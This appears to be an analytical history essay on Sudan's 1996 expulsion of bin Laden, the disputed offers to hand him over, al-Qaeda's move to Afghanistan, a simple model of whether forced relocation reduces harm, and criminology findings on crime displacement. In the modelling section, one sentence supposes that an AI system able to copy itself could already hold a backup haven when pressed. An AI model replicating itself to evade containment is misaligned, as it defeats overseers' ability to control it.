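American officials would have preferred bin Laden's imprisonment or execution in Saudi Arabia to a trial in the United States. Three of them told Gellman they had hoped King Fahd would have him beheaded, which one described as a "fantasy". Sandy Berger, the deputy national security adviser, said they wanted to send him somewhere justice was more "streamlined", according to the Mail & Guardian's *US plan to arrest Bin Laden in 1996 fell apart* (2001).

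The United States could not easily take bin Laden itself because it had not charged him with a crime. A directive Clinton signed in June 1995 made the return of fugitive terrorists a top priority, but only those wanted for breaking American law. State Department officials blamed bin Laden for planning the 1992 attack on American troops in Yemen, but prosecutors had no case ready for court, and a grand jury did not charge him until June 1998. When an interagency group discussed bringing him to the United States in 1996, a Justice Department representative reportedly said that without an indictment there was no way to hold him.

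An indictment gave American officials grounds to ask for a suspect and hold him, but they still needed the host country's cooperation, as two other cases from the same period show. In early 1995, American and Pakistani officials seized Ramzi Yousef, who was wanted for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and flew him to the United States for trial. In January 1996, after a grand jury had secretly charged Khalid Sheikh Mohammed over a plot to blow up airliners, American officials asked the emir of Qatar for help in capturing him. The Qataris first said they had him under surveillance, then reported that he had disappeared. He later became a principal planner of the September 11 attacks.

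Berger and Richard Clarke, who chaired the interagency group, told the Commission that the missing indictment had made no difference. They were sure that Sudan would never hand bin Laden to a hostile country, and Clarke added that if Sudan had been serious, the United States would have worked something out. This answer is a little too convenient, since Berger had cited the FBI's lack of evidence when Gellman asked him about the episode in 2001. But the two explanations can both be true. Officials who doubted that Sudan would deliver bin Laden had little reason to look for a legal way to hold him, and without one they could not test Sudan's intentions.

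### Other countries, and the choice of Afghanistan

The Americans also asked other governments hostile to Sudan and bin Laden whether they would take him. The Commission's staff wrote that one was apparently interested, but did not name it or explain why it did not take him. The Commission concluded from a CIA cable of 8 May that the agency might have tried to arrange his capture if another country had been willing to imprison him. Bin Laden left Sudan less than two weeks after the cable. The CIA had "very spotty" reports that he might leave but did not plan an operation to seize him.

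Susan Rice, who handled Africa at the White House, objected to merely expelling bin Laden. She wanted Sudan to hand him to a responsible authority, not let him "disappear into the ether". Simon's priority was getting him out of Sudan. He thought bin Laden would need time to rebuild elsewhere, and that the delay was worth having. Simon's view prevailed because nobody had found an authority to take him.

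Erwa told Gellman that the Americans eventually told Sudan to ask bin Laden to leave, but not to let him go to Somalia. When he said bin Laden would go to Afghanistan, he recalled, they replied, "Let him." The journalist Josh Marshall, who had been working on the same story for months, wrote on his site Talking Points Memo that the Americans objected to Somalia and "regretfully acquiesced" in Afghanistan. The accounts differ in tone, and Marshall may have relied on some of the same Sudanese sources, but in both the Americans opposed Somalia and accepted Afghanistan. An objection to Somalia would make sense, since al-Qaeda had sent trainers there less than three years earlier to help militias fight American troops.

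On 15 May, Taha faxed Carney, who was by then working from Nairobi, to say that Sudan had asked bin Laden to go and that he was free to leave. Carney wrote back to ask whether bin Laden would keep control of his millions of dollars in Sudanese assets. Taha had still not answered when bin Laden flew out a few days later. Some American officials had suggested shooting down his plane, but nobody pursued the idea seriously. The Sudanese told Washington roughly two days after he left.

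### Did Sudan offer him to the United States?

After September 2001, many people claimed that Sudan had offered bin Laden to the United States and that Clinton had turned the offer down. That claim is separate from Sudan's offer to Saudi Arabia, which the 9/11 Commission, Turki and Gellman's sources in three countries all confirmed, though they described its terms differently.

Erwa is the main source for the claim that Sudan offered to hand bin Laden to the United States. He said Sudan was ready to arrest bin Laden and hand him over when the Americans wanted more than to have him watched. But Gellman found Erwa ambiguous about who would receive him. In one version, Sudan would consider any legitimate criminal charges the Americans put forward, and Erwa called Saudi Arabia the most logical destination. Gellman's article opens with an offer to place bin Laden in Saudi custody. Marshall had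 also tried to confirm an offer to the United States, but wrote that he could confirm only the Saudi part of the story.

Miller (2008), in *Clinton Passed on Killing bin Laden?*, a review of the evidence for FactCheck.org, notes that the journalist Lawrence Wright stated flatly in *The Looming Tower* that Sudan had made the offer. Wright relied on an interview with Erwa and pointed out that the best-known people who denied the offer had not been at the meeting. Miller first answered yes to the question because of Wright's book, but withdrew that answer after a reader pointed out the Commission's findings. Turki also told the Commission that Sudan had made Washington an offer similar to the Saudi one, though it is unclear how he would have known.

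The most quoted evidence that Sudan offered bin Laden to the United States comes from Clinton. In a February 2002 speech, he said he had not brought bin Laden to the United States in 1996 because bin Laden had not yet broken American law and there was "no basis on which to hold him". Many listeners took this as an admission. Two years later, Clinton told the Commission that he had misspoken, that he had been repeating press stories, and that Sudan had never offered to turn bin Laden over. He had an obvious motive to retract a damaging remark, but in the passage that Miller reproduces, he never mentions an offer. He explains why the United States did not take bin Laden, and that explanation would hold whether or not Sudan had offered him.

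Rose's article, often cited as further proof, mainly describes Sudan's attempts, from the autumn of 1996 onward, to share intelligence files. Bin Laden was already in Afghanistan by then. Bashir wrote to a senior congressman in April 1997 to invite the FBI to examine Sudan's data, and al-Mahdi wrote to the FBI directly in February 1998. Carney told Rose that the Sudanese "were opening the doors, and we weren't taking them up on it". He was talking about cooperation and information, and he thought that not having the files might have had serious consequences for the embassies bombed in 1998. Within days of publication, Dawn summarized the article as a charge that the Americans had ignored offers that would have led to bin Laden's capture.

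Carney and Mansoor Ijaz, an American businessman who carried messages between Khartoum and Washington, also argued that other countries had urged the Americans to reject Sudan because they saw it as a rival. *When Turabi offered his services to US*, a column in Arab News, disputed that explanation. Reeves (2001), in *Washington Post reports on Khartoum's plan to bomb the US embassy*, rejected the whole story, arguing that nobody had given a believable reason why Washington would refuse useful intelligence and that Sudan's leaders were rewriting their past to avoid American retaliation. The first argument is weak, because White House officials thought Sudan was all talk and so had a reason to refuse. The second is much stronger, because after September 2001 Sudan's leaders had a strong incentive to claim that they had tried to hand bin Laden over.

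The best evidence against an offer to the United States comes from the CIA official who met Erwa one-on-one. He told the Commission that Erwa never offered to send bin Laden to the United States or any other country. Because he was in the room, his account answers Wright's objection. He also had little trust in his Sudanese contacts, and said the supposed moderates among them "were just flat-out lying". The Commission concluded that there was no credible evidence of an offer to the United States. Some records that might settle the matter are still unavailable. The Clinton Presidential Library's guide to its Sudan records, last updated in 2014, lists most of the relevant files from the White House's intelligence, legal and transnational-threats staff as closed.

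The Commission is probably right that Sudan made no firm offer, but Erwa quite possibly said his government would look at charges if the Americans had any. Sudan would have risked almost nothing by saying this, since the Americans had no charges. It would also explain why Erwa remembered making an offer and the CIA official remembered hearing none. Gellman reached a similar judgment in 2002. He doubted that Sudan would necessarily have surrendered bin Laden, but said the Clinton administration had never fully tested whether it would.

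### Who could block a decision in Khartoum

Erwa may have meant what he said but been unable to carry it out. Gellman describes him as a trusted aide of Bashir, but Bashir could not decide the matter alone.

Corda explains Sudan's behavior through *veto players*, the people or bodies whose agreement a government needs before it can change a policy. She argues that a government will reliably carry out a concession only if its veto players want roughly the same thing. She finds that an informal council, the Committee of Forty, made the real foreign policy decisions in Sudan. It had two blocs, Turabi's Islamists and the army officers aligned with Bashir. Turabi set the agenda, but he could not ignore the officers because he needed them to keep the regime in power.

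Sanctions hurt Bashir's officers much more than Turabi's Islamists. The officers raised money and bought weapons through official channels, which the American restrictions disrupted, while the Islamists moved money through Islamic banks, charities and informal networks. The officers cared most about winning the war in the south, and the Islamists cared far more than they did about Sudan's standing among Islamists abroad. Bashir therefore had good reasons to make concessions that Turabi had good reasons to keep to a minimum.

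According to Corda, Bashir had long wanted to send bin Laden to the United States, and looked into using Saudi intermediaries to get around Turabi. Turabi knew that many powerful people in Khartoum no longer wanted bin Laden there, and by some accounts he and bin Laden had come to see each other as rivals. But handing bin Laden to the Americans would have ruined Turabi's reputation with Islamists elsewhere. Before Bashir could act, Turabi used his contacts in Afghanistan to arrange bin Laden's departure. Both men could accept expulsion because it gave Bashir something to show the Americans and didn't require Turabi to betray bin Laden.

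Corda relies heavily on a single history of the period for these maneuvers, and she acknowledges that historians disagree about whether Bashir ever made an offer. Some scholars think Turabi was effectively the sole ruler in these years, in which case there was no real bargain to strike. But Donald Petterson, the American ambassador from 1992 to 1995, noted that Turabi did not control the government alone, even if major decisions rarely went against his beliefs. Corda's account also suggests that Sudan's concessions were so inconsistent because some officials meant them while others were working to undo them. In August 1995 the government limited visa-free entry for Arabs and Muslims, yet it went on hosting Hamas, Hezbollah and Egyptian militants. It expelled Arab veterans of the Afghan war along with bin Laden, but many of them came back. By some reports, Turabi welcomed bin Laden for a short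 visit in August 1997. In December 1996 the CIA's Africa division called Sudan's gestures "tactical retreats" meant to get sanctions lifted.

### Carlos the Jackal

Sudan had surrendered a famous terrorist less than two years before bin Laden left. Ilich Ramírez Sánchez, the Venezuelan known as Carlos the Jackal, had been living there under the Islamists' protection since 1993. France, which had an international warrant for his arrest, learned where he was from other intelligence services or, by some accounts, from the Sudanese. Sudan handed him over in August 1994, and he is serving a life sentence in France.

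According to Corda, Turabi himself proposed handing Carlos over to France. Carlos was a Marxist, so he had little to offer an Islamist government, and few of Turabi's followers would be upset to lose him. Bashir's officers wanted to protect their military ties with France, which was eager to have Carlos and had a warrant and a court ready. The payoff comparison therefore favored surrendering him.

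Bin Laden differed from Carlos in all these respects, so the contrast does not prove that Sudan would have surrendered him to a willing recipient. The case of the three men wanted for the attack on Mubarak suggests that it might not have. Ethiopia had a treaty with Sudan and courts ready to try them, but Sudan never gave them up. Their trial could have exposed the Sudanese officials who had helped them. Bin Laden had done business with senior members of the regime for about five years and could have told an American court a great deal about them. An American indictment in 1996 would have let Carney ask for him outright, but Turabi would still have had strong reasons to send him abroad first.

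## What al-Qaeda lost in the move and gained in Afghanistan

### The flight to Jalalabad

Bashir and Taha went to bin Laden's house to tell him he was going to Afghanistan, according to the insiders who spoke to Asharq Al-Awsat. He asked what would happen to his property in Sudan, and they promised to sell it and protect his rights. As he boarded the plane he reportedly said, "I will leave, but you won't solve your problems with the Americans." Washington widened its sanctions the following year, so hindsight may have shaped the quote.

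The 9/11 Commission dates bin Laden's departure from Sudan to 19 May 1996. That date is probably right, because Sudan notified Washington roughly two days later and the Commission cites a cable American diplomats in Nairobi sent on 21 May. The Irish Times' *The man who brought bin Laden to Afghanistan* puts his arrival in June.

Accounts of the aircraft differ more. The 9/11 Commission's staff wrote that bin Laden and his associates leased a jet from Ariana, the Afghan state airline. Abdul Qadir, the governor of the province where he landed, told the Irish Times that bin Laden came on an Ariana plane and had a visa. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a military plane. *World-wide hunt is on for terrorist leader* (Evans, 1996) reports that bin Laden's spokesman in London said he had used his own private jet and taken several wives, his children and 20 fighters. The leased Ariana jet seems most likely,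 because two separate accounts agree on the airline and the spokesman had a motive to make a forced departure sound grander. When Evans wrote, in late June, Arabic newspapers were still reporting that bin Laden was anywhere from London to Somalia.

Khalid Sheikh Mohammed later told American interrogators that the plane stopped for fuel in the United Arab Emirates. Afghanistan's foreign minister told the Commission that one of bin Laden's planes had refueled in Islamabad. Both may be right, because later flights brought dozens more militants. During the stop in the Emirates, bin Laden was in a country friendly to the United States, but Washington had no plan to seize him. The Sudanese had helped him arrange safe passage and may have helped pay for the trip.

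### What bin Laden left behind

Bin Laden was short of money well before he left Sudan. According to the 9/11 Commission staff study *Al Qaeda’s Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money*, he received about $1 million a year from around 1970 until 1993 or 1994. In 1994 the Saudi government made his family sell his share of its company and froze the proceeds, which cost him what would otherwise have been a $300 million fortune. Some American officials still believed he had that fortune after September 2001.

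Bin Laden's Sudanese businesses then began to struggle. International pressure and strains in the world economy hurt Sudan's currency, some of his companies ran short of money, and officials became less helpful. He cut his spending and appointed a new financial manager, whom his followers considered a miser.

After the expulsion, Sudan canceled the registration of bin Laden's main businesses and put some of them up for sale. A senior al-Qaeda prisoner said the government had seized everything bin Laden owned there. The Commission's staff concluded that he left with "practically nothing" and needed months to recover.

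Nobody has produced a reliable total for these losses. Bin Laden was reputed to own 35 companies in Sudan, but some may never have been his, and others were small or unprofitable. The Commission's staff did not think the Sudanese assets had ever funded al-Qaeda. They suspected that he had invested mainly to gain influence with the government, in which case Sudan confiscated money he had already spent for that purpose.

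The shortage of money also drove people away. Jamal al-Fadl, a Sudanese who worked as one of bin Laden's business agents, earned $500 a month and resented that some of the Egyptians earned $1,200. Bin Laden discovered that Fadl had skimmed about $110,000 and asked for it back. Fadl defected. According to the Commission, he walked into an American embassy in Africa a few months after the move to Afghanistan.

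FBI agents were interviewing Fadl by November 1996, and much of what the Commission later wrote about al-Qaeda's years in Sudan rests on his testimony. By early 1997 American officials finally had reliable information that al-Qaeda was a worldwide organization with a command structure and training camps. Fadl's defection may have hurt al-Qaeda more than the loss of the businesses, but it grew out of a quarrel over pay and theft that began before the expulsion. Another member, L'Houssaine Kherchtou, broke with bin Laden after hearing that there was no money for his wife's caesarean section, and he too later testified in an American court.

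Al-Qaeda lost its Libyans for a different reason. The Sudanese government told bin Laden it would give in to Libya's demand to stop sheltering Libya's enemies, and he had to tell his Libyan followers he could no longer protect them. Several renounced him in anger. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Sudanese intelligence also detained the foreign Islamists in the country and handed Libyans, Eritreans and Tunisians to their own governments. If that is accurate, Sudan handed over minor figures but let bin Laden, their patron, fly out with his bodyguards.

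More members drifted away once bin Laden was in Afghanistan. Some went on working with al-Qaeda from outside, but many disengaged entirely.

Al-Qaeda also lost its military chief, Abu Ubaidah al-Banshiri, who drowned in a ferry accident on Lake Victoria a few days after bin Laden reached Jalalabad. Banshiri had stayed in Kenya to oversee the cell there, so bin Laden had to replace him both as military commander and as supervisor for East Africa. The expulsion did not cause his death, although the timing makes the two look connected.

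The Commission concluded that al-Qaeda carried out no major operation of its own until 1998 "in large part because Bin Ladin lost his base in Sudan". This is persuasive for 1996 and 1997, when he was raising money almost from scratch and getting to know the Taliban. It explains less about the earlier period. Bin Laden had the surveillance reports on the Nairobi embassy in January 1994, but al-Qaeda stayed in Khartoum for more than two years after that without attacking.

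The Commission suggests other reasons for the delay, including Banshiri's death and trouble in the Kenyan cell. In August 1997 American and Kenyan agents searched the home of Wadi al-Hage, the cell's manager, and its members learned that someone was tapping his telephone. His successor sent a fax warning that the men in East Africa were in grave danger. But bin Laden's expulsion from Sudan had not removed anyone from Nairobi, and the cell kept operating and bombed the embassy a year after the search.

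### Guests of the Eastern Shura

Bin Laden landed in Nangarhar, an eastern Afghan province bordering Pakistan. The Eastern Shura, a council of former anti-Soviet commanders, ran the province and had kept it out of the worst of the civil war. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that already controlled much of the country, were not his hosts when he arrived.

Three of these commanders seem to have brought him there. *Usama bin Ladin's "Father Sheikh"* (Bell 2013), which is based on Pashto and Persian sources, identifies them as Engineer Mahmud, Haji Saz Nur and Fazl al-Haq Mujahid, who belonged to three different parties. They flew to Sudan early in 1996, possibly for a celebration of its independence, and invited bin Laden, who eventually accepted. If this chronology is right, he may have had the invitation before Sudan and the United States began their secret talks in March.

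It is unclear who else approved. Qadir headed the Eastern Shura, and his brother claims that the three men acted without the council's permission. Bell doubts this because the council tightly controlled the airport. When the Irish Times asked Qadir who had offered bin Laden asylum, he replied, "Talk to Professor Rabbani", meaning Burhanuddin Rabbani, then the president in Kabul. A former Taliban foreign ministry official says that a representative of Rabbani's government met the plane. Qadir, his brother and the former official all had reasons to blame somebody else.

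Bin Laden first stayed with Yunus Khalis, an elderly party leader who had built a housing development on the edge of Jalalabad for war widows, orphans and the disabled. Bin Laden called him "the Father Sheikh" in gratitude, though Bell finds no evidence that Khalis was ever his mentor. A local leader, probably Saz Nur, gave bin Laden land for a compound. In Khartoum he had lived in one of the better neighborhoods, but a reporter for The Independent found an encampment on the grass outside Jalalabad, where bin Laden's three wives had tents screened off by canvas, with separate latrines dug beside them.

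Bin Laden's strongest Afghan ally, Jalaluddin Haqqani, had worked with al-Qaeda's camps for years, but the Taliban controlled Haqqani's area, and bin Laden did not yet trust them. Jalalabad, where he went instead, was peaceful and had a functioning government with little interest in his plans. Bell takes this as a warning against assuming that al-Qaeda needs lawless territory. His evidence suggests that bin Laden needed only a few loyal friends and a local authority that left him alone.

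Bin Laden's hosts did not have to agree with him to shelter him. In 1996 he asked Khalis and other religious scholars to endorse a jihad against the American troops in Saudi Arabia. Khalis refused. He argued that no jihad was permissible as long as the lawful Saudi government accepted the Americans as guests, and that anyone who replaced the monarchy would probably enforce Islamic law less strictly. By one account, Khalis had earlier persuaded the Saudis to negotiate with bin Laden, but the talks failed over bin Laden's conditions.

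Bin Laden went ahead without him and in August 1996 published a long declaration calling on Muslims to drive American soldiers out of Saudi Arabia. It condemned the Saudi monarchy for letting them in and, the Commission notes, praised the 1983 bombing that killed 241 US Marines in Beirut as well as the attacks in Aden and Somalia. Al-Qaeda's leaders had issued a similar call in early 1992, but bin Laden now felt free to publish one. He complained that he and his allies had been "prevented from addressing the Muslims", and announced that "a safe base here is now available" in the mountains of the Hindu Kush.

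*Return of the Sheikh* (Stenersen 2017) argues that bin Laden at first wanted only a refuge for his campaign against the Saudi monarchy. His plans for Afghanistan grew after the Taliban won.

### The Taliban and Pakistan

In September 1996 the Taliban captured Jalalabad and then Kabul. At about the same time, attackers ambushed and killed Mahmud and Saz Nur, two of the three men who had brought bin Laden to the province. Until then he had kept his options open by staying in touch with Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, one of the Taliban's most militant opponents. Four months after arriving as a guest of a provincial council, he was living under a movement that ruled most of the country. Living under the Taliban turned out to be the most valuable part of the move, though he had done little in the war that brought them to power.

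The Commission thought it unlikely that bin Laden could have returned to Afghanistan if Pakistan had objected. Pakistan's military intelligence service probably knew he was coming, and its officers may have helped him travel. The army wanted a friendly government on Pakistan's western border because its main enemy, India, lay to the east. It saw the Taliban as a way to get one, and the Pakistani government gave them significant help. Many Taliban recruits were young Afghans from religious schools in Pakistan, which had taken in refugees the state schools could not.

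Pakistan also wanted trained fighters for Kashmir, the territory it disputes with India. Its intelligence officers reportedly introduced bin Laden to Taliban leaders in Kandahar, the movement's main base, to help him regain control of camps near the eastern town of Khost, where they apparently hoped he would train Kashmiri militants. Bin Laden had kept guesthouses and camps in Pakistan and Afghanistan throughout his years in Sudan, so part of his new haven already existed when Sudan expelled him.

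Bin Laden's relations with the Taliban were difficult at first. He promised to be discreet, then gave an inflammatory interview to CNN in March 1997. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, responded by "inviting" him to move to Kandahar. Officially this was for his safety, but the Commission thought Omar more likely wanted him where he was easier to control. The Pakistani journalist Ahmed Rashid saw the move as part of bin Laden's plan to get closer to the Taliban and eventually gain control over them. The danger in Jalalabad may also have been real. An account in Asharq Al-Awsat describes a serious threat to the Arabs there between December 1996 and April 1997, after which about 400 men, women and children escaped in coaches and cars.

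Bin Laden's relationship with the Taliban improved in Kandahar, helped by his money. Omar protected him even when other Taliban leaders objected. Bin Laden also had a freedom of movement in Afghanistan that he had lacked in Sudan. Al-Qaeda's members could enter and leave the country without visas or immigration checks and travel freely inside it. They bought and imported weapons and vehicles, drove with official Defense Ministry license plates, and carried cash into the country on the state airline.

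Stenersen uses an internal al-Qaeda document from 1997 to show how bin Laden's aims widened. He wanted to make Afghanistan a model Islamic state and a base for spreading revolution, the project he had failed to complete in Sudan. Both countries were on the edges of the Muslim world, far from the American influence that kept al-Qaeda from establishing a base in the Middle East.

### From paying for attacks to running them

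American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps supported by bin Laden between 1996 and September 2001. Most never joined al-Qaeda. The Commission thought that no more than a few hundred became members, although one captured operative put the membership as high as 5,000. The camps let al-Qaeda's leaders observe thousands of volunteers and recruit the ones they wanted.

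No comparable estimate exists for Sudan, but the camps bin Laden financed there and the few hundred veterans he brought from Pakistan suggest a much smaller operation.

Al-Qaeda also took a more direct role in attacks after the move. Before it, the group had mostly supplied money, training and weapons for attacks by allied groups. By February 1998 it had in practice merged with Zawahiri's Egyptian Islamic Jihad, and that month bin Laden publicly called on Muslims to kill Americans anywhere, including civilians. Within a few weeks al-Qaeda was assembling the teams for the embassy bombings, which bin Laden and his closest aides supervised directly. That spring the Saudi government broke up a plot he had organized to attack American forces in the kingdom with portable missiles, and arrested scores of people.

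Al-Qaeda carried out three major attacks of its own from Afghanistan by September 2001:

- 7 August 1998: truck bombs at the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam killed 224 people, 213 of them in Nairobi. Twelve of the dead were Americans.
- 12 October 2000: suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 American sailors on the destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden, Yemen.
- 11 September 2001: hijackers crashed four airliners in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania, killing 2,977 people.

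Only a small section of al-Qaeda worked on international attacks. Stenersen argues that a larger part was building a lasting organization that could lead future Islamist revolutions.

The attacks were also cheap. The Commission's staff put the cost of the embassy bombings at about $10,000, less than a tenth of what Fadl had skimmed, and that of the September 11 attacks at $400,000 to $500,000. These figures exclude the camps and recruiting, which cost far more. Al-Qaeda's accountant still tried to refuse $1,500 for a trip to get visas for the September 11 attacks, and bin Laden had to overrule him. Sudan's seizure of bin Laden's property could therefore slow al-Qaeda's rebuilding, but it was unlikely to make a truck bomb unaffordable.

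### Sudan and Afghanistan compared

Afghanistan was the better haven for al-Qaeda in most respects, though not in all of them.

| | Sudan, 1991–96 | Afghanistan, 1996–2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Wealth tied up in local businesses; cash short by the end | About $30 million a year, nearly all from donations |
| Freedom to organize | At least three camps; limits on public statements | A large network of camps; free movement for people and weapons |
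| Host control | Government could send him away, and did | Omar could move him, but protected him from outside demands |
| Outside access | Trading companies, bank accounts and foreign buying trips | Few banks; couriers and informal brokers; UN flight limits from 1999 |
| Exposure to attack | At least one attempt on his life; American embassy in the capital until 1996 | American missile strikes in 1998; no American embassy |

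The CIA estimated that al-Qaeda spent $30 million a year before September 2001. Bin Laden raised the money through old contacts among wealthy Saudis, mosques, and charities, some of whose donors did not know where their money was going. On the eve of the September 11 attacks, the CIA judged his cash flow "steady and secure", according to the 9/11 Commission's *Government Efforts Before and After the September 11 Attacks*. This income was also harder for a host to confiscate than farms and companies in Sudan.

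Al-Qaeda gave the Taliban between $10 million and $20 million a year, a third to two-thirds of its budget. The Taliban came to depend on this money for arms, vehicles and social projects. Bin Laden's hosts in Sudan had shared in his businesses, and some could profit from his departure by taking what he left behind, whereas the Taliban would have lost their yearly payment if he had gone.

The Taliban also had less to lose abroad than Sudan, which had diplomatic relations to repair and wanted the sanctions lifted. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognized the Taliban's government. In April 1998, Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the UN, asked the Taliban to turn bin Laden over. They answered that they did not control him and that he was no threat to the United States. Iraqi officials reportedly offered bin Laden a haven in 1999, but he declined, apparently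 because he knew how good his position in Afghanistan was.

Al-Qaeda could still move people and money in and out of Afghanistan, but with more time and trouble than in Sudan. Afghanistan's banking system was so poor that al-Qaeda relied on couriers and on about a dozen trusted *hawala* brokers, who take a deposit in one place and have an associate pay out the same sum in another. Much of this money passed through Pakistan and the Emirates, which the Commission also identified as a major transit route for al-Qaeda's operatives. In October 1999 the UN Security Council restricted flights by Taliban-owned aircraft, but charter flights to the Emirates continued.

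Bin Laden was probably safer from assassins and kidnappers in Afghanistan. In Sudan he had survived at least one attempt on his life, which he blamed on Egypt, Saudi Arabia or both, and the United States had diplomats in the capital for most of his stay. In Afghanistan the CIA had to work through Afghan agents. It planned for them to capture him and rehearsed the American part in May 1998. But senior officials doubted the plan would work, and the agency's director, George Tenet, canceled it.

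Missiles were a greater danger, because the United States was more willing to fire them after the embassy bombings. Bin Laden expected this and left Kandahar for the countryside before the bombs went off. Two weeks after the bombings, American strikes on camps near Khost missed him. That October Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, worried that if the Taliban expelled bin Laden, he might go to Somalia or Libya, where he could be even harder to hit.

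## When a forced move reduces harm, and how to measure it

Clarke feared that an expelled bin Laden would end up somewhere worse. There is a simple argument that he had little to fear. A harbored actor that can choose where to live will choose the best haven it can get. If other states pressure its host into expelling it, it has to take its second choice, which it already liked less, so it may lose a little or a lot by moving but cannot gain.

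Suppose each haven *h* open to the actor has a value *V*(*h*), and the actor lives where *V* is highest. Removing that haven can lower the maximum, or leave it unchanged if another haven tied with it, but cannot raise it. If this were enough to show that expulsion reduces harm, states pressing for expulsion could expect some benefit from expelling anyone from anywhere, without needing to know where the actor would go next.

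The argument's weak step is concluding that if the actor is worse off, everyone else is safer. It also assumes that the actor could have moved freely before, that havens don't change, and that the actor lives in only one of them.

### How a forced move can make an actor more dangerous

An actor and its victims can rank the same two havens differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bin Laden had scored Sudan 6 for comfort and income and 4 for freedom to prepare attacks, and Afghanistan 1 and 7. He would have preferred Sudan by 10 points to 8, and expelling him would have left him less content and more dangerous. This was roughly Qutbi al-Mahdi's argument for keeping him in Sudan. The mismatch can also help the states pressing for expulsion, because an actor may be putting up with a miserable haven that is ideal for attacks and have to move somewhere more comfortable but less useful.

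Moving costs can also keep an actor out of a better haven. If the move costs *K*, the actor stays put as long as *V*(new) − *V*(old) is less than *K*. With an old haven worth 10, a new one worth 12 and a moving cost of 5, it stays. Expulsion forces it to pay the 5 once, but it then has the haven worth 12. Bin Laden had invested in Sudanese land and companies that he could not take with him, so the fact that he stayed in Khartoum until 1996 is poor evidence that he thought Sudan was the better base.

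A new haven may become better or worse for the actor after he arrives. Bin Laden's improved once the Taliban took over the province where he lived and he began paying them. States whose pressure drives an actor into a country at war are taking a chance on who will govern it next.

Harbored actors also learn from being expelled. After Sudan seized his businesses, bin Laden lived on donations, and his new hosts came to depend on his payments. He may not have planned this, since he had little left to invest, but the arrangement made him harder to expel again.

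Finally, some actors do not have to move. Bin Laden could live in only one country at a time, but al-Qaeda had a cell in Nairobi and camps in Afghanistan while he was in Khartoum. An organization with branches, or an AI system that can copy itself, may already be in its second-best haven when it loses the best one. If the threat of losing a haven leads it to open two more branches, the pressure has increased the number of havens.

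The best-haven argument is most reliable for an actor that arrived recently, owns little, and could have gone to several stable countries instead. In 1996 bin Laden did not fit that description very well.

### The verdict depends on when one looks

*Net harm* is the harm an actor does everywhere after the pressure, minus the harm it would have done if it had stayed in its old haven. The total is the sum of the yearly differences, and a negative total means the pressure helped.

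Suppose an actor would have stayed at 100 points of capability in its old haven, and that each point results in one unit of harm a year. When it is expelled, it loses 60 points in money, equipment and followers. The new haven is better, so after the first year the actor gains 20 points a year until it reaches 160.

| Year after the move | Capability if it had stayed | Capability after moving | Difference | Net harm so far |
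| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | −60 | −60 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | −40 | −100 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | −20 | −120 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −120 |
| 5 | 100 | 120 | +20 | −100 |
| 6 | 100 | 140 | +40 | −60 |
| 7 | 100 | 160 | +60 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 160 | +60 | +60 |

An official who reports after three years will call this expulsion a clear success. By year 5 the actor is stronger than it would have been in its old haven, but it has still done less harm in total. By the end of year 7 later harm has cancelled out the early reduction, and the expulsion adds another 60 units of harm every year after that.

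The result depends heavily on the second column, which nobody can observe. If the actor would have grown by 10 points a year in its old haven, it would have reached 160 points there in year 7 and 170 in year 8. The expelled actor would then catch up in year 7 and fall behind again in year 8, and the expulsion would have prevented 220 units of harm over the eight years. The expelled actor's record would be the same in both cases.

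Harm may not rise in proportion to capability either. If a mass-casualty attack requires 150 points of capability, an actor stuck at 100 can never carry one out, while the expelled actor reaches 150 in year 7. A few quiet years at the start would hardly make up for such an attack.

Steven Simon favored expelling bin Laden to gain time. In this example, the actor is weaker for three years than before the expulsion. Simon's argument holds if the pressing states use those years to arrest the actor or cut off its new income. Otherwise, the expulsion mostly postpones the harm.

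### What criminologists have found

Criminologists have studied a smaller version of this problem for decades, asking whether drug dealers whom police clear off one corner just set up on the next. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of an American guide for police, describes five ways offenders can adapt: by changing the time, place, target, method or type of crime. The guide treats the replacement of arrested offenders by new ones as a separate problem.

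Displacement can still leave people better off. Criminologists call it *benign* if the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft or a drug market moves from a residential street to a remote area. They call it *malign* if the new crime does more harm, as when offenders turn to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims. By this standard, an expulsion can succeed even if the actor carries on, as long as the actor does less damage than it would have done without the expulsion.

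Crime sometimes also falls in places that police did not target, an effect known as *diffusion of benefits*. Offenders may not know how far an operation reaches, or may decide that crime in the area is no longer worth the effort. The equivalent for havens would be other governments turning militants away after seeing what sanctions did to Sudan.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had looked for displacement or diffusion. Many had checked for several kinds or in several places, for a total of about 570 checks. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each check was consistent with either effect. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks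 and of diffusion in 27%.

| What changes | Number of checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

These percentages are shares of checks, so the 26% does not mean that a quarter of the crime moved elsewhere. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare the two, the amount of displaced crime was on average smaller than the original reduction, so the projects still reduced crime overall.

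The review is good evidence against the idea that crime always moves, but the percentages are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the evaluations had weak designs and that a few reported effects without supplying data. The highest displacement rate, for crime shifting to a different time, comes from only 31 checks. Some displacement is also very hard to detect. The Center notes that offenders may move to a jurisdiction whose records the evaluator cannot get, or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. The first problem is relevant to expulsions because an expelled militant leader is almost certain to end up in another jurisdiction.

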